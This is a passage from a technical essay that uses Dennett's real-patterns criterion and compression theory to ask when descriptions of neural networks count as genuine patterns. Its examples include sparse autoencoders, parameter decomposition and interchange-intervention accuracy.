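This can seem to count too many patterns as real, and it also seems odd that a pattern's reality should depend on how much data somebody happened to collect. McAllister (2026) argues in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* that we can't set a noise threshold, such as 10%, and declare that only patterns below it correspond to something in the world, because a convention of ours can't determine what exists. The 36% limit follows from N and K, so it isn't a convention of that kind, but N still depends on how much data somebody collected.

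McAllister also argues that the noise in a dataset has nothing to do with the properties of the pattern. The same cause can therefore leave a trace that compresses one dataset but not another. For example, the same program printed frames E and F with only the noise setting changed, but bar code passes the test in E and fails it in F.

A pattern can be weak without being an accident. Any one language has fewer than 2^881 messages of 880 bits or less, and there are 2^900 possible frames, so fewer than one frame in 500,000 can have a description that saves 20 bits. The rule that is right 51% of the time also does far better than chance. On 173,000 dots it gets about 1,700 more right than half, whereas the number of correct coin-flip guesses would typically differ from half by about 200.

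As the data grow, the bits needed to state the rule become negligible, and the share of the bit map that the rule saves approaches 1 − H(p). That limit is 53% at a noise rate of 10%, 19% at a noise rate of 25%, and 0.03% for the rule that is right 51% of the time. More data can establish that a weak pattern exists without making it stronger. So although the yes-or-no test is easy to pass, we can still rank the patterns that pass it by the share they save.

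Other accounts also grade patterns. *Computational Mechanics* credits Dennett with making error-tolerant predictors central to an account of what patterns are. It reads him as saying that emergent phenomena are patterns that greatly reduce complexity for a small loss of accuracy. The rule that is right 51% of the time loses almost all the accuracy. The Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns* reports Millhouse's proposal that a pattern is less real the more complex the interpretation needed to find it. In a network, much of that interpretation is in the alignment map.

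Ranking doesn't fully answer McAllister, because bar code still gets no credit in frame F, and the program that printed F certainly exists. But Dennett's test applies to data, not to their causes, and a true account of the cause can be a bad description of the data. Vereshchagin and Vitányi imagine 100,000 tosses of a fair coin that all come up the same. "Somebody tossed a fair coin" correctly explains where the data came from but describes them badly. McAllister's case does show that failing the test is no evidence that a cause is absent.

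### Lossy descriptions and rate-distortion

In all these calculations the sender transmits the exceptions, but often nobody wants them, and a lossy description leaves them out. Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, gives the example of a phone photograph that would take up about 25 megabytes if the phone stored every pixel's color values, but takes up about 3 as a JPEG, with no difference most people would notice. Scientific laws can be lossy in the same way. Boyle's law says that the pressure of a gas is inversely proportional to its volume at a fixed temperature. Ladyman, in *Patterns All The Way Up*, counts it as representing a real pattern, though it fits the data only approximately and only when the volume changes slowly.

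Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon founded as part of his theory of communication, gives the fewest bits that a lossy description needs to keep its error within a given level. The number of bits is called the rate, and the error is called the distortion. Distortion measures how much the version rebuilt from the description differs from the original, for example by the share of wrong dots.

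A frame of 900 dots with no pattern takes 900 bits to send exactly. If the receiver will accept errors in a share p of the dots, the sender needs only about 900 × (1 − H(p)) bits. That comes to 478 bits at 10% errors, 170 at 25%, and 77 at 33%. At 50%, the sender doesn't need to send anything, because the receiver can guess each dot.

These figures are the savings in the table before we subtract the length of the rule. By Dennett's test, then, we can also call a rule a real pattern if it reaches its accuracy in fewer bits than anyone would need to reach the same accuracy on static. In frame B, bar code gets 90% of the dots right with 50 bits, while the same accuracy on static would take 478. At a noise rate of 36%, the rule has no advantage, since about 50 bits would describe any frame that well.

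The user chooses the measure of distortion, as with the distances in approximate abstraction. Vereshchagin and Vitányi note that a suitable measure for sound files only lightly penalizes dropping frequencies that people can't hear. *Structure or Noise?* (2007) uses the theory to build models of processes that change over time, because we often don't need to capture everything that would help with prediction. The method selects the model with the lowest coding rate at a fixed average distortion, so a researcher can move from the best predictor to simpler models by allowing more distortion.

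*The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) does something similar with neural networks. It replaces the weights with coarser ones and accepts the result if the network still performs nearly as well on its training data. The complexity of the coarsened network rose and then fell during training. This happened at different tolerances for lost performance, so the finding doesn't depend on one choice. The paper also points out that a lossy model can give better lossless compression, because a simple model stored with its errors may take less space than a model that makes none.

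Accepting more error doesn't always make a description much shorter. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that for some strings, raising the permitted error rate from one sixth to one third shortens the description by almost no bits.

### Kolmogorov's structure function

Rate-distortion theory gives the minimum number of bits needed for each level of accuracy but doesn't determine which level to stop at. In 1974 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed a function that identifies a stopping point for any given dataset.

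We can treat a model as a set of possibilities that includes the actual data. Such a model narrows down the outcomes without picking one. Dennett notes in a footnote that treating a chess player as rational usually rules out only ninety percent of the legal moves. If thirty moves are legal and three remain, specifying the actual move takes 1.6 bits instead of 4.9.

The structure function of data x is

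h(α) = the smallest value of log2|S|, over all sets S that contain x and cost at most α bits to describe

Here |S| is the number of members of S, so log2|S| is the number of bits needed to pick x out of the set. The function gives the best fit available at each rule cost. For frame B, assuming that its noise is truly random, the best sets run roughly like this:

| Set | Rule cost (bits) | Bits left over | Total |
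|---|---|---|---|
| Every 900-dot frame | almost none | 900 | 900 |
| Bar code with 90 exceptions | 50 | 422 | 472 |
| The same, with some of the exceptions written into the rule | 250 | 222 | 472 |
| Frame B alone | 472 | 0 | 472 |

The first 50 bits of rule remove 478 of the bits left over. Each further bit of rule removes only one, because it can only record an exception, so the total stops falling once the rule reaches 50 bits. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call the simplest model that reaches the lowest total the minimal sufficient statistic. Its 50 bits are the meaningful information in the data, and the remaining 422 are noise. A simpler model underfits because it leaves out structure, and a more complex one overfits because it includes noise.

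Vereshchagin and Vitányi's main theorem is that the sets that minimise the leftover bits also fit the data best in a stricter sense. In a good model, the data are a typical member of the set, with no simple feature that singles them out. The row of 100,000 identical tosses, for example, is a very untypical member of the set of all possible rows. The theorem states that, for any limit on the number of bits used to describe the set, the smallest set that contains the data is also one in which the data are as typical as they can be, up to a small error that grows with the logarithm of the length of the data. This holds for each individual dataset, even if the process that produced it is not among the models.

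In *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, de Rooij and Vitányi tried the idea on a picture much like Dennett's frames. They took a black-and-white cross on a 64-by-64 grid and inverted 377 of the 4,096 pixels, about 9%. Since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, they used the output length of an ordinary compression method instead, and a search program looked for the best description at each length. The description with the lowest total length took about 260 bits and differed from the clean cross in only 3 pixels, although the search had not used the clean cross. A cruder method, which inverts a pixel if at least five of its eight neighbours have the other color, left 40 pixels wrong, nearly all along the edges of the cross.

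By the saving formula, the 377 exceptions take about 1,815 bits, so the cross and its exceptions together need about 2,080. Standard compression programs did much worse on the noisy picture. The best one tested needed 2,896 bits, and gzip needed 4,008, barely fewer than the bit map's 4,096. Someone who relied on gzip might conclude that the picture contains hardly any pattern.

Separating structure from noise was harder with a small greyscale picture of a mouse. After the researchers added noise to it, the description with the lowest total was simpler than the one closest to the original, and some structure seemed to be treated as noise. They attribute this to the compression method. When no noise was added, the method found nothing to remove as noise. Yet the picture's quality began to suffer badly only after more than half of the information was gone, so a description can lose a lot of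 structure and still be useful.

The structure function therefore defines the boundary but gives no procedure for finding it. By searching longer, we can get closer to the best model at a given rule length, but Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that no procedure can get steadily closer to the figure for how typical the data are of that model. Similarly, finding one short description proves that a pattern is real, but failing to find one doesn't prove that there is no pattern.

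### How much error to accept

Dennett leaves it to the people who use a pattern to decide how much error to accept, rather than using any of this machinery to decide it. In his example, two gamblers, Jones and Brown, bet on the next dot in a series. Jones uses the bar code pattern in frame E and expects to lose a third of his bets. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he uses a much more complicated rule and expects to be wrong only 5% of the time.

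On 900 dots, Brown's exceptions take about 258 bits and Jones's whole description takes 873. Brown's description is therefore shorter as long as his rule takes fewer than 615 bits, which leaves plenty of room for a complicated rule. But Jones can work out his bets faster. If each bet wins or loses one dollar, Jones makes 34 cents per bet on average and Brown makes 90, so Jones earns more if he can place three bets in the time Brown needs for one. If a wrong bet costs ten dollars, Jones loses money and Brown still makes a profit. The best rule therefore depends on the stakes and on the time each prediction takes, which the saving formula leaves out.

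In Dennett's view, evolution has made many of these choices for us by shaping our senses and our culture. Other animals also differ in what they track. In an example he takes from the philosopher William Wimsatt, an insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time, while an anteater treats a patch of ground full of ants as a single thing. Scientists also accept high error rates to get a simple model, as when they speak of a single gene "for" a trait or assume that everyone in a market is perfectly rational. *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World* offers a formal theory in which people choose the variables in their causal explanations by balancing compression against informativeness.

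Even if users choose how much error to tolerate, Dennett argues that a pattern's reality depends on something they don't choose, which is whether betting on it makes money. Jones can defend his sloppy rule by pointing to his winnings, since he would have gone broke betting on an illusion. Astrologers also have an elaborate system of patterns, but Dennett says people have only become rich by selling those patterns, never by betting on them.

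Suppose Jones bets at even odds and always stakes the same fraction of his money. With the best fraction, his money doubles about N × (1 − H(p)) times over N bets, which is also the number of bits saved before we subtract the bits needed to state the rule. At a noise rate of 40%, he should stake a fifth of his money each time, and 900 bets double it about 26 times. But bar code at 40% noise is not a real pattern in a 900-dot frame, because it saves only about 26 bits and the rule takes 50 bits to state.

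The two tests disagree here because Jones already knows the rule. Someone who didn't know it could divide their money equally among all 2^50 rules of that length. The share bet on bar code would then have to double about 50 times to make up for what the other shares might lose. The bits used to state the rule account for having to pick it out from all the others, and with enough further data any rule that beats chance will save at least that many bits.

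A pattern's reality, then, consists only in how much a rule beats chance, weighed against the rule's length. Once we have fixed the data and the language for stating rules, this is the same for Jones and Brown, whatever errors each can tolerate. We can't infer from it which rule to use or what produced the data.

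## When does a description of a network compress anything?

The data in frame A are clearly its 900 dots. For a network, we first have to choose what the description should describe, which plain list it must be shorter than, and which parts of the description count towards its length. The same description can pass Dennett's test under one set of choices and fail it under another.

### Answers, activations or interventions

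The data to compress could be the network's ordinary answers. The adding network has 1,000 possible inputs and 28 possible totals, from 3 to 30, so a plain list of its answers takes about 4,800 bits. The description "Add the three numbers" takes far fewer bits and is always right. But descriptions that specify different orders of adding all compress these answers equally well.

The data could instead be activations. At 7 bits per number, the 768 activations that the smallest GPT-2 holds for one token take 5,376 bits. If an alignment map places the sum S in eight directions, a description that perfectly predicts the activations along those directions saves 56 bits, or about 1%. A description that predicts most swaps correctly can therefore compress the activations very little.

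When the data are the results of interventions, the sender and receiver both know the base and source inputs of each test, and the message encodes the network's answers. Two descriptions that add in different orders then give messages of different lengths, because they predict different answers after a swap.

### An illustrative budget

The figures in this example are invented, except for GPT-2's 768 activations per token. Suppose a network has ten possible answers, all equally likely after a swap. Listing the answers directly takes log2(10) ≈ 3.32 bits per test. The description has an IIA of 80%, so it correctly predicts the network's answer after four in five swaps.

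The exceptions take more bits than they do for black and white dots, because the sender must also say which wrong answer the network gave. Marking whether the description is right takes H(0.2) = 0.72 bits per test. In the 20% of tests where it is wrong, picking one of the nine other answers takes 3.17 bits, which averages 0.63 bits over all tests. The exceptions therefore take 1.36 bits per test, and the description saves 1.97 bits per test (3.322 − 1.356).

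A rule such as "T = S + z" is short enough to ignore here, but the alignment map is not. Locating a variable in eight directions among 768 activations takes 768 × 8 = 6,144 numbers. At 8 bits each, they take 49,152 bits, so the description is shorter than the plain list only after about 25,000 tests. With 10,000 tests, the plain list takes about 33,000 bits and the description about 63,000.

The break-even point moves a long way when we change one assumption at a time, although the IIA stays at 80%:

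| Change to the budget | Saved per test (bits) | Fixed cost (bits) | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.97 | 49,152 | 25,000 |
| One answer occurs 55% of the time, the others 5% each | 1.06 | 49,152 | 46,000 |
| Only two possible answers, equally likely | 0.28 | 49,152 | 177,000 |
| The description pays for a full 768-by-768 rotation | 1.97 | 4,718,592 | 2.4 million |
| The variable sits in one activation (100 bits for map and rule) | 1.97 | 100 | 51 |

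The second and third rows change the baseline, because a list of more predictable answers is shorter. The last two change what counts toward the description's length. We therefore can't tell from an IIA score whether a description compresses anything unless we also know the number of possible answers and the size of the map.

We also have to decide whether to count only the tests that somebody ran or all the tests that anyone could run. Counting all possible tests usually favors the description, since swaps are easy to run and the map is counted only once. But some tasks have too few possible tests. A network that adds two numbers from 1 to 10 has 100 inputs and only 10,000 ordered pairs of them. A map of this size could never save more than its own length on that task, even though the 19 possible totals make the plain list longer.

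### The weights as an exact rival

Unlike a cloud of dots, a network comes with a means of reproducing it, since its weights reproduce every answer without error, including the answers after swaps. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) noted in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that the weights and elementary operations completely describe a network.

Suppose the network in the budget has one million weights of 16 bits each. They cost 16 million bits, plus a short program to run them, and this cost doesn't grow with the number of tests. These are the totals in thousands of bits:

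| Tests | Plain list | Description with exceptions | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33 | 63 | 16,000 |
| 100,000 | 332 | 185 | 16,000 |
| 10 million | 33,219 | 13,608 | 16,000 |
| 20 million | 66,439 | 27,167 | 16,000 |

The weights become shorter than the plain list after about 4.8 million tests, and shorter than the description with its exceptions after about 11.8 million. For a network with 100 million weights, the second figure is over a billion. For the small GPT-2 that adds three numbers, the weights never become shorter than either, because there are only a million ordered pairs of inputs and listing their results takes about 4.8 million bits. A language model that accepts any text has no such limit on its inputs.

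After 20 million tests, the noisy description is still shorter than the bit map, so its pattern is still real by Dennett's criterion. But it is no longer the shortest lossless description, so it can be preferable to the weights only if we accept some loss or count computing time as well as length.

If we accept the loss, we can drop the exceptions. The description then takes 49,152 bits for any number of tests, and the weights take about 325 times as many. A fair comparison would also allow some loss of accuracy in compressing the weights. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording reported that networks trained on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, could not readily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters. At 16 bits each, those parameters take 1.6 million bits, still over 30 times as many as the description.

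They also warned that in complex domains a heavily compressed system tends to perform poorly. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but any small set of rules for Go leaves out much that would improve play. A short lossy description is therefore more likely to be accurate for a simple task than for a complicated one.

Counting running time can also favor the description. Predicting a swap from the weights takes two runs of the network, or about two million multiplications if each run uses every weight once, while the description needs only a couple of additions. If we add at least one bit for every 1.5 million multiplications, the weights need at least as many bits per test as the description's exceptions do, so they never become the shorter encoding. But the result depends on how we convert time to bits. Leonid Levin's measure of complexity adds only the logarithm of the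 running time to the length of a program. Over 11.8 million tests, that comes to fewer than 50 bits, so the weights would still become the shorter encoding. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) redefines information for observers with limited computing power.

### What do the weights cost?

Counting sixteen bits per weight is only one way to measure a network's description length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that existing methods measure the description length of the same weights in different ways. We can easily compute the length of a program, but it is less clear how to do the same for the function that a network computes. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) adds that the standard theory makes an assumption that neural networks violate, and it develops a version of the theory for them.

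*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) uses training to set an upper limit on the description length of a network's weights. The sender and the receiver train identical copies of the network on the data as they arrive, and the sender encodes each new item using the current copy's predictions. The receiver ends up with the trained weights, although the sender never transmits them directly. The whole message is longer than it would be if the finished network had encoded the same data, and the upper limit is this difference in length.

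The number of bits needed to send the network can fall much further if the receiver already has the training data. If training is exactly repeatable, the sender need only transmit the training program, and Lillicrap and Kording say that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognize objects. A hundred lines of 80 characters take 64,000 bits. At that length, the network becomes shorter to send than the plain list after about 19,000 tests. The noisy description needs more tests than that to save as many bits as its map takes up, so it is never the shortest of the three. The length of a message depends on what the receiver already has, as with the single letter F in Dennett's frames.

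### Pricing activations with sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers usually measure description length using the minimum description length principle, which dates to Jorma Rissanen's work in 1978. Under this principle, the best model is the one that minimizes the combined length of the rule and its corrections. Dennett's test uses the same sum, but researchers have applied it to different data.

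A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Researchers hope that each entry, called a feature, stands for one recognizable thing. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treated the autoencoder as a code for sending activations. Its cost is roughly

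bits per token = active features × (bits per value + log2(number of features))

For one autoencoder trained on GPT-2, with 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value, this gives 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 for the activations. The third case was an enormous dictionary with a separate feature for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, so that only one feature is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits for it, but their formula gives about 2,006. They appear to have multiplied the 7 bits for the value by the 1,999 bits for the address instead of adding them. At 2,006 bits, the dictionary's description is still longer than the autoencoder's but shorter than the plain activations.

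The description compresses only because the count leaves out the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that the dictionary, which rebuilds the activations, has a fixed size, while the bits needed for the features grow with every token. Leaving it out is reasonable for the real autoencoder, whose dictionary of 25,000 × 768 numbers takes about 154 million bits at 8 bits each. Saving 3,971 bits per token makes up for that after about 39,000 tokens.

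The other omission, the bits needed to send the autoencoder's errors, is more serious. The autoencoder captures 93% of the variance in the activations, and they concede that comparing it with lossless codes is "slightly unfair". With 7% of the variance left, we estimate that the errors are typically about a quarter the size of the original activations, so each takes about 1.9 fewer bits to send at the same precision. Over 768 activations that saves about 1,470 bits, but sending the features takes 1,405. The autoencoder may therefore save many bits as a lossy description and almost none as a lossless one.

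They also used description length to choose among autoencoders trained on handwritten digits, all with the same reconstruction error. When there were many features and very few were active, the features resembled whole digits. When many were active, the features resembled small patches or dots. The autoencoder with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes that several digits share.

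Minimizing the number of active features gives a different answer. Suppose two features are each present half the time, independently. Sending them separately takes 2 bits, with one feature active on average. We could instead use three features, for "only the first", "only the second" and "both". The average number of active features then falls to 0.75, but the cost by their method rises to 2.43 bits.

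### Pricing the weights that each input uses

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, applied the principle to weights instead of activations. They say a neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but unnecessarily long. Their method aims to minimize the description length of the parts used on each input. It splits the weights into parts that add up to the original weights, with each part as simple as possible and as few as possible used on any one input. It recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept these three requirements but used a different training method.

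*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. They found about 10,000 parts in use overall, of which the model needs an average of 205 per token, or 2.1%. Keeping only the parts that matter for each token raised the model's average prediction loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model reached that loss after 8% to 12% of its training.

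To group parts that work together, they count log2(k) bits for naming one of k groups each time an input needs it, plus an amount proportional to the group's size. They leave out the bits for sending the parts once, which become negligible by comparison for a large enough dataset. Each part consists of 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, so 10,000 parts take between 15 and 38 million numbers. That is about as many as the 28 million weights they decomposed, so the parts are hardly a shorter way to send the network. They also leave out the auxiliary network that predicts which parts each token needs. Based on its listed dimensions, that network has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the language model.

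Whether the result counts as compression again depends on the data. Naming 205 parts out of 10,000 at about 13.3 bits each takes some 2,700 bits per token. Naming the model's top choice for the next token takes only 16 bits, because its vocabulary has 50,277 entries. The list of parts is therefore far too long to compress that choice, but it is much shorter than a list of all 50,277 probabilities. It also reduces how much of the model a researcher has to inspect for a given token.

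Bushnaq and colleagues give an example of a short description that is useless. For every input, one could invent a separate simple part that gives the right answer on that input and mark it as needed only there. Each input would need only one part, and every answer in the training data would be exact, but the parts would form a lookup table unrelated to how the network works. To exclude such cases, they require that the answers stay the same when any combination of unneeded parts is removed. Their decomposition only partly meets this requirement. Twenty steps of searching for the most damaging combination were enough to disrupt the model's predictions markedly, though the text it generated was not complete nonsense. The gap from the original model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, was 0.83 at that point and 40.2 after 320 steps.

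They also say that the length of the weights in use is only a proxy, because they want a short description of the computation. They know of no general measure of how simple a part of a computation is.

### Pricing the whole function

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, take the data to be the function the network computes, which we know exactly, rather than a sample of its answers. The total length is the complexity of the explanation plus the length of the corrections it needs. They look for the least complex explanation whose error stays within a limit the user sets, rather than minimizing the total length, and they apply the limit to each component as well as to the final answer.

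We can divide the complexity of a decomposition into two parts. The first is the number of bits needed to describe the components and their wiring, which we can calculate. The second is the difficulty of relating the components to human concepts, which depends on the reader. A decomposition with a shorter description is therefore a better explanation only if the bits it saves outweigh any added difficulty in interpreting its components.

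The worked example is a linear classifier that reads 64 inputs and identifies an animal and its color. Each weight takes 8 bits to describe, and each box or wire in the diagram takes 16. Describing the classifier as one box takes 2,096 bits. Splitting it into three boxes, with the animal and color calculations still connected, takes 1,824. Removing that connection reduces the total to 1,744.

Because the classifier is linear, we can shorten the description further by multiplying the two boxes on the animal side into one, which replaces 136 weights with 64. By the same count, the total is then 1,136 bits, but the diagram no longer shows the intermediate step. Researchers who want to keep that step need a reason other than length. The effort a person needs to understand the description might supply one, but Gauderis and colleagues don't quantify it. They add that standard complexity measures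 assume unlimited computing capacity, which makes them a poor model of human readers.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) define "interpretive compression" as the greatest distance between any two networks that share an interpretation, given the alignment maps that we allow. They don't measure it in bits. The compression is zero if the interpretation is the network itself and we allow only one map. High compression doesn't show that a description is good, because the compression is at its maximum when the interpretation is a single black box and we allow every map, and that interpretation tells us nothing about the steps of the computation.

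They mainly use the idea to tell whether two networks share an interpretation without first working out what it is. They wrote six procedures for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10 and made 100 networks for each. Their score, based on how similar the networks' activations are, averaged 0.43 among the four procedures that sort the numbers and 0.01 between those and the two that count them. They also proved that the higher the interpretive compression, the less this similarity can guarantee that two networks share an interpretation.

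The measure leaves out the lengths of the interpretation and the alignment map, so we can't use it to decide whether a description passes Dennett's test. It also depends only on the two most dissimilar networks. A count in bits would depend on how many networks fit the interpretation, because that number determines how much more the sender must transmit to single out one of them.

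## Is the leftover error noise or a further pattern?

A description's errors may themselves follow a rule. Brown, the second of Dennett's two gamblers, finds such a rule in the dots that Jones gets wrong in frame E, and using it cuts the error rate from 33% to 5%. Brown tells Jones that what Jones calls noise is really pattern and that Jones's own pattern is only an appearance, and Jones replies by pointing to his winnings.

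Jones's and Brown's descriptions can both be right. Brown's winnings show that many of Jones's errors follow a rule, but not that the bar code pattern is unreal, because Brown's rule is bar code with a further rule added.

### When is a longer rule worth stating?

Adding to a rule makes the rule longer and the list of exceptions shorter. By the saving formula, the addition shortens the whole description if

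extra rule cost < N × (H(p1) − H(p2))

where p1 is the error rate before the addition and p2 the error rate after it. For Jones and Brown the limit is 900 × (0.915 − 0.286), or about 566 bits. If Brown needs 400 bits to state what he has found, his description of the frame is 166 bits shorter than Jones's. If he needs 600, he would do better to use Jones's rule and list the exceptions. With 9,000 dots the limit rises to about 5,700 bits.

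The limit also depends on how much error there is to remove. The noise in the frames is only pseudo-random, so Brown could in principle predict all of it by stating the routine that produced it. Suppose stating the routine takes 300 bits. In frame E, listing the exceptions takes 823 bits, so stating the routine instead saves 523. In frame D, where only 1% of the dots are wrong, listing the exceptions takes 73 bits, so stating the routine saves bits only if the data contain more than about 3,700 dots.

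The condition also keeps Brown from mistaking chance for a pattern, because a rule for truly random errors will almost never save more than a few bits.

### Errors in a deterministic network

Truly random noise stays random however many dots we collect. A trained network has no such noise if we leave out the last step, in which a language model usually picks each word at random from the probabilities the network has computed. A description's errors are then a fixed function of the input.

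Anyone with a network's weights can predict every error, so there is always a perfect Brown, and the errors trivially follow some rule. Researchers want to know whether they follow a short one.

If nobody has found a short rule for the leftover error, one may still exist, or there may be none, in which case we can only list the errors or run the network. A failed search can't show which is true, so the best evidence that no short rule exists is the repeated failure of methods that work elsewhere.

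Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) collected evidence of this kind in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*. They measured the error, meaning the part of the activations that sparse autoencoders failed to rebuild, on about 247,000 tokens in three language models with 2 to 9 billion weights. Weighted sums of the original activations predicted about half of this error and over 90% of the variation in its size. Large autoencoders also did badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

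These predictions don't shorten any message, because they need the activations that the message is supposed to convey. But they show that much of the error is systematic, and Engels and colleagues think some of it consists of features that a larger autoencoder would learn.

The other part of the error looks more like noise. In the middle layers it stayed about the same size as the autoencoders grew, if the number of active features was held fixed. New autoencoders trained on this part alone rebuilt it poorly and found features that were harder to interpret. But a different method, which used the autoencoders of earlier layers, reduced it, so at least some of it can be described better. When the researchers removed this part from the activations, the model's predictions got worse in proportion to its size, so it also matters to the network.

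### Splitting the inputs

Even if nobody can correct a description's errors, a short rule may predict where they occur. Suppose a description of yes-or-no answers is wrong on 20% of inputs. If the errors are scattered at random, listing them takes 0.72 bits per input. If they all fall in a known 40% of the inputs, where the description is right only half the time, listing them takes one bit for each of those inputs and nothing for the rest. The average is then 0.4 bits per input, although the number of errors is the same.

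*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) looked for the inputs on which a description of a network holds exactly. The networks classified how the meanings of two sentences were related. The researchers took 1,000 examples and linked two of them if swapping activations in each direction gave the answer predicted by the description. Then they searched for the largest group in which every example was linked to every other.

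Such a group can exist even if the errors have no pattern. With 64 inputs and an 80% chance that any two are linked, there will usually be a group of about 18 that are all linked. A group is therefore weak evidence of a pattern until someone finds a boundary that also holds for new inputs.

Li and colleagues added this step in 2026. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that any failure comes from the description and not the network. They accept a group if at least 98% of its pairs are linked, because a few stray failures would otherwise break up a good group. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which group an unseen input belongs to.

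In their logic puzzle, a small GPT-2 had learned to judge whether "(A and B) or C" is true of six tokens. A and B each require two of the tokens to differ, and C requires two others to match. The starting description, that certain activations in layer 7 hold the final answer, was right in about 78% of swaps. The inputs fell into two groups, those where "A and B" is false and those where it is true. Swaps nearly always worked within a group but often failed between groups.

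When "A and B" is false, the answer is the same as C, so activations that hold only C will look as if they hold the answer. Suppose the activations hold exactly C, and A, B and C are each true half the time. The description then fails when C is false in the source input and "A and B" is true in only one of the two inputs. That happens in 19% of swaps, which would give an IIA of 81%. This is close to the measured 78%, so most of what looked like noise came from a missing variable.

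Li and colleagues then added "A and B" as a variable and found activations that matched it almost perfectly. They repeated the procedure on an earlier set that matched it less well, which separated A from B. This gave a full account of the steps and ruled out "(A or C) and (B or C)", a different calculation that always gives the same answers.

Here the better description replaces the old one, which was wrong about what the activations hold. The new variable lies along one direction in the space of 768 activations, so specifying that direction at 8 bits per number takes 6,144 bits. If the new description makes almost no errors, it saves that many bits over about 8,000 swaps, and 90 inputs provide enough pairs for that.

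A second experiment used the language model Gemma 2 and lists of ten clauses such as "John fills a cup with beer". It tested the positional description, in which the model finds the right clause by its place in the list. Only 24% of pairs passed in both directions. The method put the first three clauses and the last in the well-described group and the middle six in the other, much as Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by inspecting each position. On new inputs, the rule "first three or last" picked out a group with an IIA of 90%. A classifier that used a sparse autoencoder's features reached 98%, but nobody can state its rule in a phrase. As with Jones and Brown, the choice is between a simpler description with more error and a more complex one with less.

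In the third experiment, Li and colleagues looked for activations in Llama 3.1, a larger model, that hold the language of a city separately from its country or time zone. The IIA was 14.3%. Splitting produced a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two cities in the same group shouldn't change anything, so the high IIAs are not evidence that the activations hold the language. The same is true of the puzzle's second group, where the answer is always "true". For the cities, splitting showed how the description fails but didn't suggest a better one.

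Li and colleagues note that someone must supply the description to be tested, and that most of their examples have a single variable. When several variables interact, there may be no large group to find.

### Combining partial descriptions

If a description fails on some inputs, another may succeed on them. Pîslar and colleagues tested this on the network that adds three numbers, at layer 7, where the numbers are no longer fully separate but the total isn't complete. Their candidate descriptions included "these activations hold the third number" and "these activations hold the sum of the first two". A search assigned each of the 1,000 inputs to a candidate that worked for it or, if none did, to the trivial description that the activations hold the total. The trivial description is always right but gives no information about the steps.

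The researcher chooses the IIA that each description must reach on its own inputs. The search then covers as many inputs as it can without using the trivial description. The stricter the requirement, the fewer inputs the search can cover. Combined descriptions covered more inputs than single ones when the required IIA was between 90% and 100%, but not when it was 80%.

The figures are clearest for a second task, in which the same kind of network evaluates 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". With no errors allowed, no single description covered more than half of the inputs, but one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When an IIA of 80% was enough, every description covered all the inputs, alone or combined. Combining descriptions is therefore useful only if 20% errors are too many.

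These coverage figures make the combinations look somewhat better than they are, because the method scores only swaps between inputs that share a description. If the 75% is made up of one group with half of the inputs and another with a quarter, these swaps are only 31% of all swaps.

The search also produces a list of inputs instead of a rule. For the adding network, a list with three possible labels takes about 1,600 bits, which is small compared with a million possible swaps, but it doesn't label any input that isn't on it. Pîslar and colleagues imagine a network that adds in a different order depending on the size of the first number. A rule like that would turn the list into a further pattern, but their search doesn't look for one.

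Gur-Arieh and colleagues explained the positional description's errors in the middle of a long list by proposing two further mechanisms. In the lexical one, the model uses the word in the question, such as *pie*, to find the clause that contains it. In the reflexive one, the model follows a pointer to the answer itself, having worked out that pointer at an earlier stage. It needs this pointer when the answer comes before the queried word in the clause, because a model that reads from left to right can't store anything about *pie* at the earlier word *Ann*.

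To tell the three apart, they chose pairs of inputs for which each mechanism predicts a different answer after a swap. They ran 150 swaps for each of 8,000 combinations of positions. Then they fitted a description that adds up the three mechanisms, with position as a blurred signal that is sharp at the ends of the list and wide in the middle. They scored each description by how closely its probabilities matched the model's, with 1 for a perfect match:

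| Description | Score |
|---|---|
| Position only, as a sharp signal | 0.44 |
| Every clause equally likely | 0.50 |
| Lexical and reflexive mechanisms, without position | 0.67 |
| All three, with position as a sharp signal | 0.85 |
| All three, with position as a blurred signal | 0.95 |

By our count, the best description has 44 adjustable numbers for each kind of question, or 352 bits at 8 bits each, which is very little for 1.2 million swaps. The score overstates how well the description fits single swaps, because the researchers averaged the 150 results for each combination before comparing them, so differences between individual prompts don't count as errors.

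The new description still includes position, which the old one relied on alone. In many of the old description's errors, the model chose a clause close to the one that position predicted, and leaving position out of the new description lowers its score by more than a quarter. Position alone is enough for the first and last clauses, so anyone who asks only about those can keep using the simple description.

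### Does the leftover do anything?

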